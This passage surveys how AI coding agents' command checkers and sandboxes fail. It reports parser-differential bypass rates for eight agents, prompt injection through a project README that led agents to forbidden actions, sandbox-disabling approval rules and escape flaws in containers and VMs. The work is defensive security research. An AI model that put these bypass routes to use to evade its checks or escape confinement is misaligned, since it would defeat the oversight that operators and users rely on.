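Newer tools often intercept calls inside the program because switching to a separate monitor is slow. Two of these, zpoline and lazypoline, overwrite the instructions that enter the kernel with jumps to the tool's code. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examines both tools and lists pitfalls, several of which resemble Garfinkel's.

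Both tools miss some system calls. Even `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, makes more than 100 before the tool's code has loaded. A program can also avoid interception by starting another program without the environment variable that loads the tool. The researchers discovered this when one of their tests did it by accident.

The tool zpoline may mistake data for an instruction and overwrite it, damaging the program. Another tool, lazypoline, changes instructions while the program is running, so another thread may execute one that is only half rewritten.

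The researchers' alternative, K23, uses a slow but complete tracing method while a program starts. It then rewrites only the instructions recorded during an earlier trial run, which numbered between 7 and 92 in the nine programs tested. A kernel feature called Syscall User Dispatch catches system calls made by any other instructions. In a test that repeated a trivial system call, that feature alone took 15.3 times as long as normal, while K23 took 1.28 to 1.39 times as long. Across server and database tests, K23 kept about 98% of normal speed, compared with 57% for the kernel feature alone.

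K23 can therefore intercept every call with little overhead, but it doesn't guarantee that a decision about a call is safe. If a policy built on K23 reads a file name from shared memory and then lets the kernel read it again, the policy has the same race that Watson exploited. K23's code also runs in the same process as the program it monitors, and Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that some other mechanism protects its memory.

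Developers of agent sandboxes face the same choices as developers of early system call filters. *ClawLess* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that intercepts system calls as they enter the kernel, and notes that some calls need different permissions depending on their arguments. The main difficulty is reading those arguments safely.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses a method closer to Ostia's. It leaves fixed rules about files to the kernel. When a command tries to connect to a restricted network address, a supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the kernel never rereads the command's memory. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule without a race, it refuses the operation, which gives up some fidelity for safety. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command.

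Races also still occur in the programs that set up containers. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) studied a 2021 flaw in one widely used program, runc. It checked a folder and then had the kernel look it up again by name. The interval between the two steps was typically at most 28 microseconds, and an attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 attempts. The fix introduced another flaw, which became public in 2023.

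An attack may fail only because the attacker was too slow, so such repairs are hard to test. Naeem and Henry's tool, Chronos, pauses the program between the check and the use until the attacker's change is complete. With this pause, the same attack succeeded in all 100 attempts. Two simpler tests that looked only at the outcome wrongly classified the vulnerable version of runc as fixed in 800 trials where the change had not taken effect in time. Chronos also helped the researchers find incomplete repairs in two other programs, chrony and rpm.

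## What happens when the checker and the shell read a command differently?

A coding agent's checker parses a command's text, and then a real shell parses it again. If they parse it differently, the shell can run a command other than the one the checker approved, even when nothing changes between the check and the use. Security researchers call this mismatch a parser differential.

This design makes sense because models write ordinary shell commands, which a real shell runs faithfully. It also spares developers the work and risk of emulating a shell. But to judge a command, the checker may have to interpret almost as much of the shell's language as it would to run it.

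In the ParseGap study (November 2026), Li counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 58 concerned ten widely used coding agents and 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces three of OpenClaw's flaws to an allowlist that compared text without parsing it as the shell would.

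### Parsing, arguments and confinement

Li distinguishes three boundaries at which a checker's decision can stop matching what happens on the computer.

The checker and the shell can parse the same text differently, either in where one command ends and the next begins or in which words belong to a command. The checker may parse the text as a single harmless command when the shell parses it as two.

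At the argument boundary, the checker and the shell read every word the same way, but the checker has no information about what the program will do with its arguments. A program for displaying or sorting text may also have an option that writes a file or starts another program. Some programs also behave differently depending on environment variables, which a command can set for itself.

At the confinement boundary, a command does something that the user's chosen sandbox would have blocked, because the checker's approval removed the sandbox.

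A perfect parser would prevent only the attacks that rely on the checker and the shell parsing a command differently. Other attacks would remain possible, just as the indirect routes that Garfinkel described stayed open even when a sandbox judged each system call correctly.

### Eight checkers compared with bash

Li used differential testing, which compares how two systems handle the same input, on eight coding agents: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Li ran each command through the agent's unmodified checker and, separately, in bash 5.2 inside a container with no network connection. Monitors recorded which programs the command started and which files it changed.

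The main policy allowed the agents to inspect files but not change them. It listed 18 inspection programs, a few read-only git commands, and restricted forms of two more powerful tools. A checker failed a case if it allowed a command that broke this policy when bash ran it. Li left out commands that turned out to do nothing forbidden, since allowing those is not a mistake. This left 4,174 attack cases.

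The table gives results for two sets of attacks, along with the number of harmless read-only commands each checker sent to the user for approval.

| Agent | Argument cases allowed (of 55) | Attacks from templates allowed (of 968) | Harmless commands sent for approval (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 43.3% | 3 |
| Cline | 44 | 42.7% | Not comparable |
| Roo Code | 41 | 45.9% | 4 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 9.3% | 4 |
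| Gemini CLI | 41 | 4.2% | 6 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 2.1% | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 0.9% | 28 |
| Continue | 9 | 2.5% | 18 |

The failures had 17 root causes after Li merged variants of the same mistake. Seven were parsing errors, and five involved arguments, environment variables or redirected output. One was a fault in the order of permission rules, and two concerned confinement or the detection of dangerous commands. The last two were default settings that let an agent run almost anything when no person was present.

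Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI shared one of the parsing errors because both use tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser. In some cases, the parser treated a second command as part of the first command's arguments. Mistral Vibe has 15 checks for individual programs, and Gemini CLI had a rule that explicitly forbade the hidden command, but neither safeguard checked that command because the parser hadn't identified it as one.

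Qwen Code's worst fault occurred after parsing. The checker correctly detected a command nested inside another and set the decision to "ask the user", but a later step matched the outer command to an allow rule and changed the decision to "allow".

Codex avoids many parsing errors by not interpreting complicated commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits a command line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. Otherwise, it applies the user's rules to the whole line as one call to the shell, so a rule for an ordinary program doesn't match. This approach probably explains both Codex's low rate of template attacks and its many unnecessary requests for approval. It helped little in the argument cases, which use plain words.

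Every checker allowed some of the argument cases, even Mistral Vibe with its 15 special checks. Listing the dangerous uses of each program is unreliable because whoever writes the list has to think of all of them. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found the same weakness in 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that agent users had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they were meant to. Completing a list would take an average of 217 more commands.

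### Do these flaws matter in use?

To test whether the errors had real effects, Li ran the complete products with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced a forbidden effect. Fourteen ran with the user's restrictions in force, and the other two used Continue's permissive default. With restrictions on, the attacks worked in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the attacks that failed with DeepSeek did so because the model itself refused.

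In these trials, the models were asked directly to run the prepared commands, so the results show that the flaws are reachable but not how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller test, the instructions were hidden in a project's README file. OpenCode produced the forbidden effect in 4 of 4 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2 of 4 with DeepSeek. Roo Code did so in 5 of 5 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1 of 5 with DeepSeek.

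A flawed checker can still be useful against attacks that don't exploit its flaws. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted misleading instructions and malicious resources in 23 coding tasks and ran 2,500 trials across six agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. Lists of allowed commands and lists of forbidden commands both reduced successful attacks. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the first and slightly more with the second. Switching on automatic approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. Zhu and colleagues also found that permitted commands could sometimes perform a forbidden operation, which agrees with Li's argument cases.

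### When approval switches off the sandbox

In read-only mode, Codex's operating system sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 argument cases. Li then added rules allowing the inspection programs, as a user might do to avoid repeated questions. Under these rules, Codex's checker allowed 39 of the 55 cases. Codex runs commands allowed this way outside the sandbox, even in read-only mode. The sandbox did not start in any of ten live attacks on this configuration.

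OpenAI documents this behaviour, which Li counts as a defect. In OpenAI's definition, an "allow" rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without asking. A "prompt" rule makes Codex ask first, and OpenAI's main example, for viewing GitHub pull requests, is a "prompt" rule. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends such rules for specific exceptions because they are often better than giving every command wider access.

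The documented design is still hazardous. A rule matches the beginning of a command, so an exception for a text tool covers every option the tool has. Users can also create a rule from Codex's interface to avoid future prompts, and may not realise that the rule also removes the sandbox. If the program already works inside the sandbox, they lose a lot of protection only to avoid a prompt.

Other products also link approval to confinement. Cursor, another coding agent, runs allowlisted commands immediately and other shell commands in the sandbox when possible, according to its *Run Modes* documentation. An earlier Cursor page stated explicitly that allowlisted commands skip the sandbox's restrictions.

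If the user has turned on the sandbox, Claude Code starts a command inside it. If the command fails there, the model may request a retry outside the sandbox, and Claude Code approves the retry without asking the user if an allow rule matches the command. Claude Code also has a strict mode that disables these retries.

Users of Claude Code can also list programs that should always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code runs a command line outside the sandbox only if every command in it matches the list. Lines that change folder, redirect output to a file or contain a nested command stay inside. The sandbox therefore stays on when the text is hard to interpret, and a mistake is more likely to make a command fail than to expose the host.

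Some agents have no built-in sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, reports that Mistral Vibe and OpenCode rely on permission rules alone. If their checkers wrongly allow a command, no sandbox limits what it can do unless the user runs the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

### ShellPlan, a checker that runs the command itself

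Li also built a replacement called ShellPlan. The model still writes shell commands, but no shell runs them. ShellPlan handles each command in five steps:

1. It translates the text once into a plan, which records each program, its arguments and how the programs connect. It accepts only part of bash's language and escalates everything else, which means asking a person.
2. It checks each program against the user's policy. Interpreters and programs whose purpose is to run other programs also go to a person.
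3. It checks the arguments against a specification for that program, which lists the permitted options and the number of file names.
4. It checks where any output will go. Before running git, it also inspects the project's git settings, because these can make git start other programs.
5. It fills in variables and file name patterns, checks the resulting arguments again, and asks the operating system to start each program directly.

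The specifications list what a program may do, so if the author forgets a harmless option, the user has to answer an unnecessary question. If they listed forbidden options instead, a forgotten entry would let an attack through. For instance, `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, writes to a file if it receives a second file name, so ShellPlan permits only one. The specifications are essential, because an early version of ShellPlan without them allowed 32 of the 55 argument cases.

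Running the checked plan closes the parsing boundary because the check and the action use the same copy of the request. Ostia's helper avoided races in much the same way. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* independently suggests running allowlisted commands directly, without a shell. To close the confinement boundary, ShellPlan never changes the operating system's sandbox, whatever the result of its check.

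But ShellPlan still has to expand variables, match file names, connect programs and redirect output as bash would, so it is a partial shell emulator. It needs much less code than the emulated shells described earlier, because it runs real programs such as grep, but it can have the same kinds of flaw. Li's first audit of ShellPlan found 15 root causes, including 8 that affected security, and the second found 18, including 6 that did. In the third audit, none of 21 new attacks succeeded under the policies that covered them, but it did find a case where a command with permission to write in the project could alter git's own files.

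### What the two theorems promise

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. Under the single-interpretation theorem, none of a command's text reaches a shell, whether or not ShellPlan approves the command. If ShellPlan does not approve the command, it runs no part of it and opens none of the files the command would redirect output to. If it approves the command, every process it starts directly is either a program in the approved plan or one of a fixed set of read-only checks.

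The effect-containment theorem also covers what those programs do, provided every program in the plan has a specification. In that case, the only processes that can start are those in the plan, ShellPlan's own checks, and helpers that trusted settings call for. The only files that can change are approved output destinations, temporary files that the sorting program creates, and an index that git refreshes.

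Effect containment depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project, so installed programs, inherited environment variables and settings elsewhere on the computer must be trustworthy. The second is that each program behaves as its specification describes, so no permitted option can unexpectedly write a file or start a program.

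The assumption about programs matters most, because the argument boundary is where people misjudge what programs do. Li tested part of this assumption and found that, for all 1,213 options tested, ShellPlan and the real programs agreed on whether the option takes the next word as its value. None of the 85 permitted git settings started an unexpected program in 765 runs. These results are reassuring for the program versions in the test container, but a later version could add an option or change an existing one.

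The theorems also leave out much of what developers want from an agent. They don't cover reading secrets outside the project, and effect containment can't apply to test runners and build tools, because these execute whatever code the project contains. When Li allowed the Python test runner pytest, 44 of 398 approved commands had effects outside the read-only policy, and pytest caused all 44. Containing such programs requires an operating system sandbox.

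### The cost in lost commands

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases. It escalated 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands, fewer than Continue, Mistral Vibe or Codex. It approved none of 316 ordinary commands that did more than read. The checkers that escalated fewer commands than ShellPlan under the same policy approved between 12 and 53 of those 316.

Li also gave ten models a mixture of attack tasks and harmless tasks under four conditions.

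| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Weaker models accounted for most of the 19 harmless tasks lost with ShellPlan. The six strongest models completed 56 of 60 tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without it, while the four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with it and 33 without it. Strong models could usually rewrite a command after ShellPlan refused it. The test was also unfavorable to ShellPlan, because 40 of the 100 tasks were deliberately written to call for shell features it does not support.

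Recorded sessions from other agents are a more realistic test, and the results were more uneven. Li set the test plan before running ShellPlan on 60 such sessions. In the 48 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, ShellPlan approved 75% of the read-only steps. In the 12 from the agent OpenHands, it approved none of the 108 read-only steps, because every command began by changing folder, which ShellPlan does not support.

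Changing folder and running one unlisted program that numbers lines accounted for 90% of the escalated read-only steps across all 60 sessions. ShellPlan could easily support both, but it would then have to track the current folder between steps. Janus's mistakes with its copies of kernel state show that such records can go wrong.

For the commands from the SWE-bench sessions that ShellPlan did run, its output matched bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. Other tests found two mismatches. In one, ShellPlan gave a nested command empty input instead of text from the surrounding pipeline. The command finished normally with part of its output missing, a silent error of the sort agents often fail to notice. This was the only definite wrong result among 434 commands that ShellPlan approved from a public collection of bash commands. The other mismatch was a missing slash at the start of a folder's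 path in an unusual configuration.

### What the attack cases leave untested

Li is the study's only author and designed both the defence and most of the attacks against it, so Li could easily overlook the same possibility when writing a specification and when testing it. Li plans to release the code and complete proofs after the affected companies have had 90 days to repair their products. Outsiders can then attack ShellPlan. In Monty's first bounty round, outsiders quickly found something the developers had missed.

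The 4,174 cases also cover less than their number suggests. Almost nine in ten came from two sets that Li generated by filling in templates or mutating other inputs, so many of them test the same few mistakes. The argument cases are more varied, but there are only 55. In the trials with models, none of the 90 attempts succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) describes a gate designed on similar principles and a test that would be useful here. The gate checks structured actions, each with a named operation and the exact files it affects. Of 65 trial commands, 25 had forbidden effects without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless commands. Each approval is valid only once and only for the same files with the same contents, which limits what an attacker can change after the check.

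Jing then deliberately introduced 50 small faults into the gate, and the test suite detected 46 of them. One of the four it missed made the gate resolve a declared file's path without following symbolic links. The suite missed it because no test case contained a path with a symbolic link. Running the same exercise on ShellPlan would show how much its perfect score depends on the cases chosen.

The benchmark also had no person to approve escalated commands, so every escalation stopped the command. In ordinary use a person decides, and Chen and Lin cite figures showing that users accept 93% of approval requests. Some of the attacks that ShellPlan stopped would probably have gone ahead if a tired developer had been answering its requests. Unnecessary requests therefore weaken security as well as inconvenience users.

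Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, where it stopped all five read-only attacks that worked on Codex alone. The trial exposed a flaw that no command checker could prevent. Before the model took its first turn, Codex examined the project with git and ran a program specified in the untrusted project's settings, outside the sandbox. In a separate test, another process kept replacing a folder while ShellPlan was writing to it. ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the project in 1,000 rounds, but 741 of them ended in an error that it did not handle.

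### CARE gives each command a risk score

CARE, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed, tries to judge any shell command instead of accepting only a well-understood subset. It first simplifies the text, for example by decoding disguised parts and unwrapping commands that start another shell. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the type of operation, the files involved, known attack patterns and suspicious structure. The total is a weighted sum:

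risk = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command with a total score below 0.15 and blocks one at 0.35 or above. In between, it blocks a command at once if the evidence is strong enough and otherwise sends it to a language model. In one example, a command that started a new shell scored 0.6 for its operation and zero for everything else. Its total was 0.18, so CARE sent it to the model, which correctly identified it as an attempt to install something that would run later.

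Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It detected 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.6%. The language model judged only 23 of the 549 commands, and its contribution was to keep three safe ones from being blocked.

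A lower threshold for automatic approval makes CARE miss fewer unsafe commands but block more safe ones. In a version without the language model, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection to 96.8%, but that version then blocked 23.1% of safe commands.

In another test, using the language model made CARE less effective than its fixed rules alone. A model wrote 600 attack commands, and without protection 74.8% of them succeeded in a container. The fixed rules, which block every borderline command, reduced this to 37.3%. When the language model decided borderline cases, 52.5% succeeded. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have been too lenient because it had also written the attacks.

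CARE and ShellPlan were tested on different commands, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the designs fail in different ways. ShellPlan refuses commands it can't interpret, which can make it useless for an agent with unfamiliar habits. CARE assesses nearly every command, so it interferes less with ordinary work. In a test of 300 harmless tasks, agents completed 57.0% with CARE and 57.3% without it. But CARE can only reduce parser differentials, not rule them out, because it sends approved commands to a shell that parses them again. It also judges each command separately, so it can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps.

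If 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss the other 24 and block about 90 safe commands. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore say that CARE only partly reduces risk, and they recommend a sandbox to contain the commands it misses.

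## How do containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines compare?

A command that gets past a checker can still do only what the layers beneath it allow. Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines all run the real grep, but they differ in which kernel handles its system calls and what an attacker can reach from that kernel.

### One file read by three routes

Suppose the TODO search has reached `src/app.py`. grep makes one system call to open the file and another to read its first 4,096 bytes.

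In a container, the host's kernel handles both calls. It follows the path through the container's view of the file system, checks permissions and copies the bytes into grep's memory. Docker containers usually get this view from overlayfs, a part of the kernel that combines several folders into one and keeps changes separate. All of this code runs with the kernel's full privileges on arguments that grep supplies. A hostile program could instead supply arguments that trigger a flaw in the code.

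In gVisor, the calls go to the Sentry, a user-space kernel that interprets the path and checks permissions itself. A second process, the Gofer, opens the file on the host and sends the Sentry a descriptor, much as Ostia's helper did. The Sentry then makes its own read call to the host and passes the bytes to grep. According to gVisor, a program in the sandbox cannot directly choose the arguments of that host call. Edera, which has a competing product, notes that current versions by default let the Sentry do more of the file work itself, starting from descriptors the Gofer supplies. This is faster, but it lets the Sentry open files on the host, which the stricter setting forbids.

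In a Firecracker microVM (a small virtual machine with few devices), grep's calls go to the guest kernel, which is ordinary Linux with its own file system on a virtual disk. The guest kernel follows the path to find the data, say in eight 512-byte sectors starting at sector 81,920. It puts a request for those sectors in memory that it shares with Firecracker. Firecracker checks that they are within the disk, multiplies 81,920 by 512, and reads 4,096 bytes from position 41,943,040 of a host file that holds the whole virtual disk. If the guest kernel still has the data in memory from an earlier read, it returns the data without sending Firecracker a request.

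| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What interprets grep's path | The host's kernel | The Sentry | The guest kernel |
| What makes the host read call | grep | The Sentry | Firecracker |
| What the host's kernel looks up | The path that grep supplied | A file that gVisor requests | A position in one large disk file |

A microVM can offer a real Linux kernel behind a narrow interface. Linux has about 350 system calls because programs need links, permissions, locks and much else, but a disk needs little more than read, write and flush. The guest kernel turns all the file features into these few operations, so Firecracker needs no code for them. Nobody has to reimplement Linux, because the processor runs the guest kernel's own instructions and stops them from accessing the host's memory.

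A practical drawback is that when the agent creates a file such as `notes.txt`, it is saved inside the virtual disk and the developer's project folder does not change. A product can copy files in and out or share a folder with the guest, but sharing a folder makes the host handle paths again. Prasakis (2026) informally surveyed coding agent users in *SideKernel*, and their answers suggested that they find file sharing cumbersome. Even so, 12 of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists have a separate kernel, while seven share the host's by default.

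gVisor leaves more of the file work to the host than a virtual machine does, which avoids keeping a second copy of the same data in memory. But sandboxes that start from the same image may then read the same files on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) warns that this exposes them to attacks that infer information from hardware timing.

### Five products on one machine

In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov published measurements of five sandbox products, all with default settings on the same Linux server. Arrakis, E2B and Microsandbox run microVMs, each with a different monitor. gVisor is a product in its own right, and the version of Daytona they tested uses containers. (Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June, and Prasakis lists it as offering both containers and microVMs.)

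| Product | Type and main component | Host system calls, light workload | Host system calls, heavy workload | Calls the filter allows | Attack primitives reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM, Cloud Hypervisor | 5 | 8 | Filtered, number unknown | 12 | 1 |
| E2B | MicroVM, Firecracker | 13 | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM, libkrun | 22 | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
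| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container, runc | 57 | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

The light workload ran `echo` 100 times, and the heavy one started Python and loaded two data packages 100 times. The researchers counted how many different system calls reached the host's kernel from the monitor, the Sentry or the container. An attack primitive is a kernel feature, device or special file that earlier attacks have used, such as the `bpf` system call, which loads small programs into the kernel.

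Arrakis ranks first and gVisor fourth for host system calls, but gVisor ranks first and Arrakis last for attack primitives. The rankings differ because the measurements concern different boundaries.

The system call counts cover the calls that the mediator makes to the host in normal operation. For the microVMs, they hardly change between workloads, because the guest kernel handles Python's calls. But an attacker who takes over the mediator can try any call that its filter allows, which means 55 calls in E2B and 84 in gVisor. Microsandbox normally makes only 22 calls, but it has no filter, so an attacker who takes over its monitor could try any call the host offers.

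The researchers tested the attack primitives from inside the sandbox. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most of these requests, so a reachable primitive is usually a way to attack the guest kernel first. The setup of E2B's guest, including ordinary users' limited access to devices, seems a more likely explanation for its low count than Firecracker's filter, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov partly credit. The filter restricts the monitor's calls to the host, not a program's calls to the guest kernel.

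The leak test checked whether 28 details visible in the sandbox matched the host's. Arrakis revealed the host's processor model because of a default setting that operators can change. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware, because the Sentry did not replace them with its own values. Daytona had ten leaks, including the serial numbers of the host's disks, and most of the ten result from sharing the host's kernel. A leak can help an attacker choose an exploit or recognise the machine later, although it does not itself let the attacker escape the sandbox.

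Daytona is also not representative of containers in general, because it starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's usual system call filter and several other protections. An ordinary Docker container would probably have done better on attack primitives, though it would still share the host's kernel.

### Why reachable does not mean exploitable

A primitive counted as reachable if the request reached the code that handles it. An attacker still needs an unpatched flaw in that code, and other protections may block the attack. The result also depends on which kernel contains the flaw.

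Two recent flaws in vsock, which connects virtual machines to their hosts, could let an ordinary Linux user gain higher privileges (CVE-2024-50264 and CVE-2025-21756). In a container, an attacker could use them directly against the host's kernel. In a microVM, the same attack would affect only the guest kernel, and only if the operator had chosen a vulnerable version. The attack would mostly fail in gVisor, which does not forward vsock connections to the host.

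Microsandbox and Daytona can therefore pose very different risks even though both have 11 reachable primitives. Exploiting one primitive in Daytona may give an attacker control of the host, while an attacker in Microsandbox would still have to get through the monitor.

However, the guest kernel adds little extra protection. Arrakis and Microsandbox run commands as the guest's administrator by default, so an attacker may be able to send hostile requests to the virtual devices without exploiting the guest kernel. Most of the protection then depends on the monitor.

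Public flaw records fit this picture only roughly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 flaws published in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, and 11 in the five products' main components. All four flaws in runc could lead to an escape, and at least three of them involved races or misdirected paths while runc set up a container's files. None of the three in gVisor could lead to an escape, but two in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor might. libkrun had no published flaws, but it also had no public fuzzing or academic study, so people may not have looked hard for them.

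### gVisor's missing system calls

gVisor's compatibility table for ordinary PC and server processors lists 350 system calls, of which gVisor supports 274 fully or partly and leaves out 76. The 2019 version supported 237. By January 2021 the number had risen to 260, according to *G-Fuzz* (2024). For ARM processors, gVisor lists 250 of 294 as supported.

Ordinary programs run better than the 78% coverage for PC and server processors suggests. At least a dozen of the missing calls are obsolete, deprecated or also absent from current Linux. Others restart the machine or load code into the kernel, which an agent seldom needs to do. When a more common call is missing, most language runtimes and libraries can use a supported alternative.

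Other gaps do make gVisor less compatible, but they also make it harder to attack. gVisor has no `perf_event_open`, the system call that gives programs access to the processor's performance counters, so an agent can't use those counters to find slow code. But attackers have used flaws behind that call in Linux, and it is one of the 14 primitives in the five-product comparison. gVisor also lacks at least three of the others, including `bpf`.

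A missing system call usually returns an error that the program can handle, but a partly supported one is more likely to fail silently. For example, a program can use `msync` to save changes from memory to a file, but gVisor does not guarantee that all the data reaches the disk. Programs can also ask Linux to notify them when a file changes, but gVisor reports only changes made inside the sandbox. If the developer edits a shared file on the host, a test server in the sandbox may keep using the old version.

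Leaving out code does not always improve security. gVisor's two leaks came from information it did not yet emulate. Emulating that information would have hidden the host better, though it would have added a little code to the Sentry.

### Virtual devices are emulators too

A virtual machine avoids reimplementing Linux, but its monitor still has to emulate hardware. Each virtual device reads requests from the guest, tracks its own state and acts on the host, so it has the same kinds of flaws as an emulated shell or an antivirus engine.

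In May 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw of this kind in QEMU, which can imitate a complete PC. The flaw, called VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), was in QEMU's imitation of a floppy disk controller. The controller stored incoming commands in a fixed-size area of memory. For some commands, it did not return to the start of that area at the right time, so a guest could write past the end and possibly run its own code in the QEMU process on the host.

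The faulty code dated from 2004. Few virtual machines still used floppy disks in 2015, but QEMU included the floppy controller by default, and removing the virtual drive did not remove the controller. Other virtualization products, including Xen, had also adopted QEMU's device code, so faithfully emulating old PC hardware exposed many hosts even though almost none of their guests needed it.

Firecracker, by contrast, emulated only four devices at its launch in 2018: a network card, a disk, a serial console, and a keyboard controller that the guest can use only to shut down. Its developers later added a vsock connection to the host. A guest doesn't need a graphics card or a floppy drive to run an agent's commands. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) explain in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* that the minimal set of devices also lets Firecracker make fewer system calls and run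 with fewer privileges than QEMU.

A short list does not make the remaining devices safe. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe four flaws in monitors and their supporting code, all published in 2026:

| Component | Flaw | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's PCI support | Writes outside the intended memory | Takeover of the monitor |
| Firecracker's jailer, which sets up its restricted environment | Follows a symbolic link | Overwriting of host files |
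| Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk | Uses memory after releasing it | Full escape |
| Cloud Hypervisor's support for a disk image format | Allows an image to refer to another file | Exposure of host data |

Firecracker's PCI flaw illustrates the trade-off between fidelity and attack surface. PCI is the standard way for a PC to connect devices. Firecracker did without it for years and added it as an option in 2025. Less than a year later, the new code had a published flaw that might allow an escape. Nobody had published a complete escape that used the flaw, and an attacker would have had to defeat further protections.

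Both monitors are written in Rust, which evidently did not prevent every memory error. These flaws were in Firecracker's own code, so its filter, the tightest of the five products', could only limit what an attacker did after taking over the monitor.

Some device emulation runs in the host's kernel, where a flaw is more dangerous. The gVisor project cites the code that imitates a processor's interrupt controller and an optimisation that speeds up device work by moving it into the kernel. This code can be more complex than a simple system call. gVisor does not emulate devices.

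### What nested virtualization costs

Some agents need to run a virtual machine inside their sandbox, for example to test an operating system image or start another agent's sandbox. If the sandbox is itself a virtual machine, this requires nested virtualization, which gives the guest access to the processor's virtualization features.

Firecracker doesn't offer hardware virtualization features to its guests. iximiuz Labs' *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)*, a guide for users of an online training service, explains that this keeps the attack surface small but prevents guests from running ordinary virtual machines. The service therefore also offers Cloud Hypervisor, which exposes these features "at the cost of a slightly larger attack surface".

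Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor and makes the same tradeoff by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a program in its guest could open `/dev/kvm`, the device that controls KVM, Linux's built-in support for virtual machines. The device reported a current interface version and support for up to six virtual processors. They did not create a virtual machine, but any program running as the guest's default user apparently could have.

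To let a guest start its own virtual machines, the host's kernel has to imitate part of the processor's virtualization hardware, using complicated code that runs with full privileges. Arrakis therefore gives an agent a more complete computer than E2B does, but it also exposes more of the host's kernel to attack. The researchers don't know whether Arrakis's developers intended this. If an operator's agents never start virtual machines, the feature adds risk for no benefit.

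Removing it would lower Arrakis's count of reachable primitives only from 12 to 11. The count is a poor measure of the size of the change because an obscure file counts as much as a large interface to the host's kernel.

### More host kernel code than expected

In 2020, Anjali and colleagues tested whether a separate kernel reduces how much of the host's kernel runs. They ran small programs for ten minutes each to exercise the processor, network, memory and files, and used a coverage tool to record which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran. They then tried to filter out background activity by measuring an idle machine.

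| Environment | Host kernel lines run | Compared with ordinary Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | 63,163 | |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 23% more |
| Container | 90,595 | 43% more |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 44% more |

Firecracker ran less host kernel code than the container, but gVisor ran slightly more. Both used KVM in this test, which is part of the host kernel. Firecracker used it to run its guest, and gVisor used it to intercept system calls. gVisor also depended on much of the kernel code that containers use. In the file test, gVisor and the container ran the same 1,703 lines of overlayfs code, while Firecracker ran none of it because its guest's whole disk was a single host file.

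These results are a reason not to judge a design by where its kernel is. They don't show that gVisor is as easy to attack as a container, because a line of kernel code that runs during ordinary work may be very hard for an attacker to misuse. How often the code runs and what calls it also matter. In the memory test, the container called one of the kernel's main memory functions more than a million times, compared with 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 for Firecracker. gVisor requested memory from the host in 16 MB blocks and divided it up itself, so the program inside had little control over each host call.

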